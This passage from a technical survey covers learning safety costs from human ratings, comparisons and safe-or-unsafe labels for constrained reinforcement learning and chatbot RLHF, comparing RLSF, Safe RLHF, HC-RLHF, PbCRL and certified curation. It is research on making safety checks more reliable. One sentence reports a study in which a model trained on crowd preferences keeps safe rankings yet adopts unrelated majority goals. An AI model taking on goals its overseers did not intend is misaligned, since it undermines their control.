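Here x_ij is the score that rater j gives to response i, and m_i is the average score that response would get from all possible raters. The term h_j is how much harsher or milder the rater is in general, and v_ij is the rater's settled opinion of this response beyond that general harshness. Finally, e_ij is random error, such as a slip of attention or a choice between 3 and 4 that could have gone either way.

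If the designer picks k raters at random and averages their scores, the average differs from m_i with a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}{k}$$

where each σ² is the variance of one of the three terms. All three shrink as k grows, so more raters always make the average more stable. If a single psychiatrist's reliability is 0.27, as in the pooled result of Jafari and colleagues, the average of three has a reliability of 0.53. By the same formula, nine psychiatrists would reach 0.77 and 25 would reach 0.90. Another panel of 25 psychiatrists from the same population would then give nearly the same averages.

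Whether this solves the problem depends on which term is large. If it is random error, either adding raters or having the same people rate again will solve the problem.

Collecting more ratings does not remove disagreement about values. People asked again give the same opinion, and recruiting more people measures the average opinion more precisely but leaves raters as divided as before. If ten raters think a response is harmless and score it 1, and ten think it is dangerous and score it 5, the average is 3. Under a budget, this response counts the same as one that all 20 raters consider moderately harmful. The average also depends on whom the designer recruits. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a panel with fewer university graduates would have given higher scores on average, whatever its size.

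Raters' general harshness is partly an error and partly a matter of values. Some raters give low scores because they misunderstand the scale and need better instructions, while others understand it but believe that chatbots should never advise suicidal people.

Jafari and colleagues claim that better measurement can't resolve the psychiatrists' disagreement. This claim is well supported for boundaries but uncertain for the two harm scores, because they have no repeated ratings like those Kreutzer and colleagues collected, which would show how much of the disagreement is random.

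Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging experts' scores is a policy choice, because the result may match no expert's judgment. They recommend recording which approach each rater follows and treating strong disagreement as a reason for more caution. Constrained reinforcement learning can do this because a CMDP can have several costs. A designer could give each group of raters its own cost and budget and require the agent to meet all of them. If the groups object to different things, the agent has to respect all their objections. If one group is stricter about everything and the budgets are equal, that group alone determines what the agent may do, and the designer has in effect chosen its values over the others'.

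## Building a numeric cost from comparisons and safe or unsafe labels

Setting a separate budget for each group of raters still requires numbers from every group, but most researchers who train agents on safety feedback avoid asking people for numbers. Instead, evaluators compare two clips or two chatbot answers, or mark each one as safe or unsafe. A neural network, called the cost model, learns from these judgments to assign a number to any behavior, including behavior nobody has judged. Constrained training, usually with PPO-Lagrangian, then uses that number as the cost.

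The numeric cost still needs a zero point and a unit before a budget can apply to it, and the methods differ mainly in where they get both.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most methods that learn from comparisons use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden score C, and the chance that a person picks item A as the more dangerous of two depends only on the difference between their scores:

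$$P(A\text{ judged more dangerous than }B)=\frac{e^{C(A)}}{e^{C(A)}+e^{C(B)}}=\sigma\big(C(A)-C(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Under the formula, people pick A half of the time when the scores are equal, 73% of the time when A's score is higher by 1, and 88% of the time when it is higher by 2. For a clip, the score C is the sum of the costs of its steps. Training adjusts the cost model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

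As in SCoRa, the comparisons depend only on differences in cost, so they don't determine the zero point. People's inconsistency sets the unit, which is the gap in cost at which 27% of answers reverse the order of the two costs. Large gaps are very hard to measure because reversals become so rare. At a gap of 5, about seven answers in 1,000 are reversed, and at a gap of 10, about one in 20,000. Gaps of 10 and 100 are therefore indistinguishable in any realistic data set.

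If the comparisons come from a program that never makes a mistake, the scores have no fixed unit, and their size depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores.

### Costs from safe or unsafe segments

Chirra and colleagues avoid both problems by allowing only two costs, 0 for a safe state-action pair and 1 for an unsafe one. The total cost is then the number of unsafe steps, which has a natural zero and unit, and the designer sets the budget in advance. Their method, RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback), alternates between two stages. First, the agent acts and the evaluator labels segments of its runs. Then the cost model learns from all the labels so far, and PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy with the learned costs.

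The evaluator marks a segment as unsafe if it contains any unsafe step, so the cost model has to work out which step was to blame. Let p(s,a) be the model's estimate that an action a in state s is safe. A segment from step i to step j is safe only if every step is:

$$p(\text{segment is safe})=\prod_{t=i}^{j}p(s_t,a_t)$$

Choosing the estimates that make the evaluator's labels most probable fails for long segments, because the product of the steps' safety probabilities shrinks towards zero. If each step has an estimated 99% chance of being safe, the product is 90% for ten steps but only 0.004% for 1,000. An "unsafe" label on the longer segment then barely changes the estimates, since the model already gave that label a probability of 99.996%, while a "safe" label causes a huge correction. When Chirra and colleagues tried this approach, the gradients either exploded or quickly vanished.

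They therefore replace the probability that at least one step is unsafe with the probability that all of them are:

$$1-\prod_{t=i}^{j}p(s_t,a_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\prod_{t=i}^{j}\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Every step now simply inherits the label of its segment, and the task becomes ordinary classification of single steps. The best possible estimate is

$$p^*=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

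where n_safe and n_unsafe count how often the step occurs in safe and in unsafe segments. The model gives a step a cost of 1 if this estimate is below one half.

Harmless steps that often appear in unsafe segments then get a cost too. Suppose the delivery robot starts every round by leaving the mail room, and 60% of its rounds include a close pass in the lobby. If each round gets one label, leaving the mail room appears in more unsafe rounds than safe ones, so it gets a cost of 1. Chirra and colleagues prove that the overestimate of a policy's cost equals the expected number of such wrongly marked steps, and that only labels for single steps guarantee an overestimate of zero.

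Overestimates can also persist, because an agent that avoids a place wrongly marked as unsafe collects no further labels there to correct the mistake. When Chirra and colleagues kept only the labels from about two rounds of data collection, the agents became overcautious, and the researchers suspect this feedback loop was part of the cause.

### When an evaluator misses something unsafe

Because these errors only add cost, Chirra and colleagues conclude that any policy that stays within budget under the learned cost also does so under the true cost. Their proof assumes that segments labeled safe never contain unsafe steps. This is true if a program assigns the labels from the true cost, but people sometimes miss a brief hazard.

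The rule for turning estimates into costs tolerates some labeling errors. If evaluators overlook a certain unsafe step in 20% of the segments that contain it, they still label the other 80% "unsafe", so with enough data the step keeps its cost of 1. Random false alarms on single steps disappear in the same way. This is an advantage over adding up raw labels, where a false-alarm rate of 1% reduced a budget of 25 to about 15.

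The guarantee fails once evaluators overlook the same hazard more than half the time. If they miss 60% of the passes behind a person's back, the model gives all such passes a cost of 0, and a robot that makes 30 of them per round appears to have its whole budget left. Rare hazards can also be missed by chance. A step that occurs in only three segments, each with a 20% chance of a miss, has about a 10% chance of getting more "safe" labels than "unsafe" ones. In practice the network also learns from similar steps, which makes these chance errors less likely but doesn't help with hazards that people systematically overlook.

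RLSF's way of reducing the number of labels could make these mistakes last longer. It shows the evaluator a run only if the run contains enough states that are new to the feedback data. In tests on two tasks, this worked better than choosing runs at random or by the cost model's uncertainty, with a similar number of labels. Chirra and colleagues point out that an agent will keep visiting places whose cost is too low, and so receive the feedback that corrects them. But this works only if the evaluator sees those visits, and RLSF stops showing runs once the places they visit are familiar.

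### Results with labels from a program

Chirra and colleagues compared the average of six RLSF runs with the best single run of PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost, a demanding standard. Five of their eleven benchmark tasks show the range:

| Task | One label covers | Budget | True cost: reward | True cost: cost | RLSF: reward | RLSF: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | one step | 40 | 26.2 | 34.2 | 24.7 | 35.1 |
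| Car Goal | one step | 40 | 27.4 | 41.7 | 24.3 | 41.3 |
| Point Push | one step | 35 | 6.0 | 26.1 | 2.7 | 30.5 |
| Point Circle | a run of 500 steps | 0 | 45.3 | 0.4% of steps | 36.4 | 1.9% of steps |
| Walker2d | a run of 1,000 steps | 0 | 2,947 | 0.16% of steps | 2,783 | 0.05% of steps |

The learned cost worked nearly as well as the true one on Point Goal, but only when every step had its own label. The obstacles there are small and the robot touches them briefly, so one label for 1,000 steps gives little information about where the danger was. With longer segments on this task, the overestimate grew and performance dropped sharply. The other Goal and Push tasks and all three driving tasks also used single-step labels. In the driving tasks, an untrained agent drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe.

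For Point Goal, the program labeled an average of 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps, or 7.9 million steps. No person could supply that many labels. At the 14 ratings a minute that White and colleagues measured, it would take more than a year of working day and night. Point Circle needed only about 890 labels, one per run, because the robot is unsafe there whenever it crosses a fixed boundary. People could realistically label whole runs, but these experiments show such labels working only on position and speed limits.

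The learned cost also transferred to another robot. Chirra and colleagues trained the four-legged Doggo with a cost model from the simple Point robot, after removing information about the robot's body from the model's input. On the Goal task, Doggo earned a reward of 1.20 and incurred a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 when trained with the true cost. This supports Ray and colleagues' conjecture that costs are easy to reuse, at least when the hazards stay the same.

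### Learning the budget from labels as well

RLSF needs a budget in advance, but a person who can recognize an unacceptable run may not be able to state a budget. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) assumes that both the cost and the budget are unknown. Each run has one label indicating whether its total cost was within the hidden budget.

The TraCeS paper first discusses learning the cost and the budget as two separate numbers, but many combinations fit the labels equally well. For example, adding the same constant to the budget and to a run's total cost changes no prediction. Its main model, TraCeS, instead gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the probability that the run is safe, so a step with a factor of 0.9 lowers this probability to 90% of its previous value. Unlike an RLSF cost, the factor depends on what happened earlier in the run.

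Training then requires that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\log \hat P_t\Big]\ge\log d$$

where P̂_t is the factor for step t and d is the share of runs that must be safe. Before discounting, this is slightly stricter than requiring an average safety probability of d. Low and Kumar set d to 0.9, so the limit has a clear meaning even though nobody has named a cost. They report results close to those of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. Here too a program supplied the labels, and a person would have to judge the total danger of a run instead of looking for one unsafe moment.

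### Comparisons and labels together

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used both comparisons and safe or unsafe labels to train chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the common practice of training a chatbot on a reward model learned from human comparisons. A single reward model has to combine helpfulness and harm in one score, so they trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm.

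Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech and financial crime. The annotators then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank higher than a refusal for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

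Annotators agreed more when they judged safety and helpfulness separately. They agreed 66.5% of the time on safety and 69.0% on helpfulness, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Agreement on safety was still modest. If these figures count choices between two answers that are equally likely to win, guessing would produce 50% agreement, and 66.5% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.33. Mixed preferences carry another risk. Lin and Brown (2026) show in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that a model trained on them can rank safe behavior above unsafe behavior and still adopt the majority's unrelated goals.

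The cost model learns from the comparisons and the labels at once. Let y_w be the more harmful answer in a pair and y_l the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal L_C=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)\big]$$

The first part is the Bradley-Terry model. The second pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. If the comparisons put answer A two units above answer B, scores of 12 and 10 fit them as well as scores of 1 and −1. If annotators also marked A unsafe and B safe, the second part favors 1 and −1. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, much as SCoRa interprets a rating.

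The labels put zero at the border between harmless and harmful answers, so harmless answers have negative costs. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but found this too hard to enforce and limited the average instead. Nine harmless answers at −1 can therefore offset one very harmful answer at +9. They set the limit by hand, at 0 in the first round of training and at a stricter −3 in the next two. The labels don't determine how many harmful answers an average of −3 allows, so the researchers had to measure that afterwards.

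The price of cost follows a different rule from the one in ordinary PPO-Lagrangian:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\bar C-\tau\big)$$

Here C̄ is a moving average of the cost model's scores, τ is the limit and α sets how fast λ changes. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ above zero. The cost applies once per answer instead of once per step, so a constant error in the scores doesn't accumulate as it does over a 1,000-step robot run. Scores that are 0.01 too low loosen the limit by 0.01.

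Three rounds of training with the method on Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that is now long out of date, cut the share of answers that people marked harmful from 53.1% to 2.5% on test prompts chosen largely to provoke harmful answers. People also found the final model more helpful than the original in direct comparisons. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none matched the adjustable weight on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4.

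Another test showed that both kinds of feedback contributed. A cost model trained only to classify answers as safe or unsafe reduced harm much less than the combined model. Without the labels, the cost had no meaningful zero, so the researchers could not adjust λ and used a fixed weight instead.

In the second and third rounds, the cost model misclassified about 15% of test answers and ranked about a quarter of the pairs differently from the annotators. These test answers differ from the final chatbot's answers, so the error rates may not carry over. If they did, the model's mistakes would far outnumber the chatbot's harmful answers, and its average score would be a poor way to tell whether 2% or 4% of answers were harmful. The figure of 2.5% is more trustworthy because it comes from people.

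### A safety test that relies on the cost model

Safe RLHF adjusts the average cost during training but gives no guarantee about the finished chatbot. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one in a method called HC-RLHF. During training they replace the average cost with a pessimistic estimate:

$$\hat{\mathbb E}[C]+K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb S}[C]\le\tau$$

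The first term is the measured average, and Ŝ is the standard deviation of the scores. The factor K grows with the confidence the designer asks for and shrinks as the amount of data increases. Chittepu and colleagues make K several times larger than it would be in a standard statistical test, because training tries many policies on the same prompts and some of those policies will look safe by luck.

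The finished model then answers m prompts that played no part in its training. It passes if

$$\bar C+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\le\tau$$

where C̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of its scores, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found". Suppose the average is −0.1, the standard deviation is 2, the limit is 0 and δ is 0.1. With 4,000 prompts the left side is −0.06, and the model passes. With 100 prompts it is 0.16, and the model fails, because so few prompts leave too much doubt.

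According to the theorem, the method returns a model above the limit with probability at most δ if future prompts resemble the test prompts and the average score is normally distributed. But the limit applies only to the learned cost model's scores. If the cost model scores friendly but dangerous medical advice as −1, every such answer counts as evidence of safety, and testing on more prompts makes the estimated average more precise without correcting this error.

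The zero point is an even more basic problem. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone and deliberately leave out the label terms of Safe RLHF, so nothing in their data connects a score of 0 to the border between safe and unsafe. Adding 0.1 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well but turn the pass in the example into a failure.

The HC-RLHF experiments share this limitation. In 30 trials, the method never returned a model above the limit, but the check used scores from the same cost model. In one trial at each of five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4's comparison of the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts is better evidence of actual safety. It judged HC-RLHF less harmful on 46 prompts, more harmful on 29 and equal on 25. It also judged HC-RLHF more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30.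 The pessimistic constraint therefore seems to help, even though the guarantee does not cover what people would call harm.

A designer could fix the test by having people judge the final answers. If they marked none of 300 randomly chosen answers as unsafe, the designer could be 95% confident that they would mark fewer than 1% of all the answers unsafe, whatever the cost model's mistakes. The test would still miss any hazards that all the judges overlook.

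### A correct ranking with the wrong average

Even a cost model that ranks every run correctly and correctly classifies each as safe or unsafe can mislead training. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, make this their main criticism of cost models based on Bradley-Terry. In many tasks, most runs have a low cost and a few have a very high one. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle often ends up in a position where it hits several more. Models trained on comparisons tend to produce scores that spread evenly around the middle, so they understate the cost of the worst runs.

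Five runs under a budget of 25 are enough to show the problem:

| Run | True cost | True cost minus budget | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −23 | −3 |
| 2 | 5 | −20 | −2 |
| 3 | 12 | −13 | −1 |
| 4 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 151 | 126 | 2 |
| **Average** | **40** | **15** | **−0.6** |

The learned scores have the right order and the right signs, so an accuracy test would show no errors. But their average is below zero, so training would treat the policy as safe even though it exceeds its budget by 15.

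Rescaling the learned scores would not help, because multiplying them all by ten leaves the average negative. The fifth run's score has to rise relative to the others, but comparisons contain little information about how far, since people would pick that run as the worst almost every time whether its cost was 151 or 1,000.

Li and colleagues keep the comparisons and labels of Safe RLHF but change the treatment of unsafe runs. In their method, PbCRL (Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning), the label part of the loss is

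$$-\log\sigma(-C)\;\text{ for a safe run},\qquad -\log\sigma(C-\delta)\;\text{ for an unsafe run}$$

In this formula, δ is the width of a "dead zone" above zero, not a probability as in HC-RLHF. Training now pushes the scores of unsafe runs above δ rather than just above zero. If this raised both unsafe scores in the table by 2, the average would be 0.2, and training would detect the violation.

The researchers compared PbCRL with the same kind of cost model without a dead zone, with RLSF and with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost. Each entry gives the true cost, followed by the reward:

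| Task and budget | True cost known | No dead zone | PbCRL | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 / 23.5 | 27.0 / 24.3 | 18.5 / 23.4 | 8.2 / 5.8 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 / 4.8 | 41.9 / 4.1 | 34.9 / 3.2 | 20.1 / 1.1 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 / 9.0 | 50.8 / 9.0 | 37.5 / 8.7 | 4.3 / −2.0 |

Without a dead zone, agents exceeded the budget on all three tasks, although their learned cost was close to its limit of zero. On Button, the cost model without a dead zone was slightly more accurate than PbCRL's (82% against 80%), but its agent exceeded the budget by 27%. This is good evidence that accuracy is the wrong test for a cost model. The problem was smaller on three running tasks, where these agents stayed within budget on one and exceeded it by 12% and 18% on the other two.

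The low scores for RLSF are compatible with its earlier success on Point Goal, because Li and colleagues tested it with few labels, whereas Chirra and colleagues gave it millions. Li and colleagues allowed each method 20,000 queries, which would cover only 20 runs of 1,000 steps if each step were labeled separately. They attribute RLSF's low scores to the overestimate that long segments cause.

### How far the dead zone solves the problem

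Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, a dead zone gives every unsafe run a higher score after each training step than it would have without one. They describe this as recovering the heavy tail of the true costs. But the proof covers only the label part of the loss and assumes each run's score can change independently. The result would also hold if all unsafe scores rose by the same amount, which would not make the fifth run in the table any worse relative to the fourth. The measurements are more convincing. On the Goal task, the dead zone reduced a standard measure of distance between the learned and true cost distributions from 42.7 to 16.8.

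In the tests, a width δ of 1 worked best, while 0.1 corrected too little and 2 made the agent too cautious. The researchers could tell because the simulator provided the true costs, which a designer who needs a learned cost doesn't have. PbCRL therefore adjusts δ during training until the cost model predicts the same share of unsafe runs as the labels show. This works when the model misplaces the border between safe and unsafe runs, but it would not fix the example in the table, where two of the five runs are already over the border in both columns.

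Labels collected during training also mattered. PbCRL used 18,000 queries on stored runs before training and 2,000 on the agent's own runs during it. Without the later 2,000, the cost on the Goal task rose from 18.5 to 22.7, above the budget of 20.

The Bradley-Terry model's formula does not force the scores to be symmetric. Skalse and colleagues proved that suitable comparisons can determine costs exactly if people make mistakes in exactly the pattern the model assumes. In their robot and driving tests, Li and colleagues used a program that made the comparisons without mistakes, so the answers contained no information about the size of the gaps. Human comparisons might reveal moderate gaps better, but they would still fail for the rare disasters that matter most, because nearly everyone gives the same answer when the gap is 10 or more.

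A designer can also limit something that labels do measure, such as the share of unsafe runs, which TraCeS restricts. The learned scores in the table are as good as the true costs for this purpose. However, a run with a cost of 151 then counts no more than one with a cost of 30.

The only test of PbCRL with human feedback used the Safe RLHF data to train a small language model. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked its answers as more harmless in 82.1% of comparisons, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. The experiment, which Li and colleagues call preliminary, doesn't show whether the average learned cost matched the true one, because nobody knows the true cost of a chatbot's answers.

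### Checking a cutoff with 200 labels

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses learned safety scores only to rank runs, and sets the cutoff with separate labels. The method learns from a fixed collection of recorded runs, so the agent doesn't explore while it trains. A network learns a safety value for each state from comparisons of short clips, and a run's score is the average value of its states. The method keeps the runs that score above the cutoff and trains a policy to imitate them.

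To choose the cutoff, an evaluator judges whether each of 200 randomly selected runs exceeded the budget. The method starts with the strictest cutoff, which keeps the top 15% of runs, and tests whether more than a quarter of the kept runs could be unsafe. About 30 of the 200 judged runs will be above this cutoff. If just over a quarter of all kept runs were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe runs among those 30 would be less than 10%. So if the evaluator finds no more than four, the cutoff passes, and the method tries a looser one. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last cutoff that passed. If even the strictest cutoff fails, the method gives no certificate and makes a cautious selection instead.

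The method guarantees at most a 10% probability of certifying a selection with too many unsafe runs, however bad the scores are. If a poor ranking mixes unsafe runs into the top group, the method detects this from the labels and does not certify the selection. HC-RLHF lacks this protection because it checks the cost model against the model's own scores.

The certificate covers the training data, not the policy. Haroon and Fleming obtained a certificate on four of 15 simulated tasks, while the policies stayed within the budget on 12, including tasks where the method had issued no certificate. Imitating only the runs that were actually within the budget also succeeded on 12 tasks, but required a label for every run. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, yet the policy had a cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Certificates also became rare when the researchers required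 cleaner data, and no task qualified when they allowed at most 5% of the selected runs to be unsafe.

Replacing the 200 yes-or-no labels with exact numeric costs brought no improvement. The comparisons also added little to coverage, since a classifier trained on 200 labels alone kept 11 tasks within the budget. Their main benefit was that all the labels could be used to check the cutoff. Three established methods that use the exact cost of every step kept only five, four and two tasks within the budget. The strongest of them was safe in all 36 runs after Haroon and Fleming retrained it on certified selections from the four tasks. On this benchmark, the choice of training data mattered more than the detail of the cost signal.

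The safe or unsafe labels came from the simulator, which added up the cost of each run and compared it with the budget. A person would have to do the same while watching, for instance by keeping track of whether the robot came too close to someone 24 times or 26. In Haroon and Fleming's tests, random errors in the comparisons made the selections worse but never led to a false certificate. An evaluator who consistently counts too few incidents is more dangerous, because the method would certify unsafe runs with the same stated confidence.
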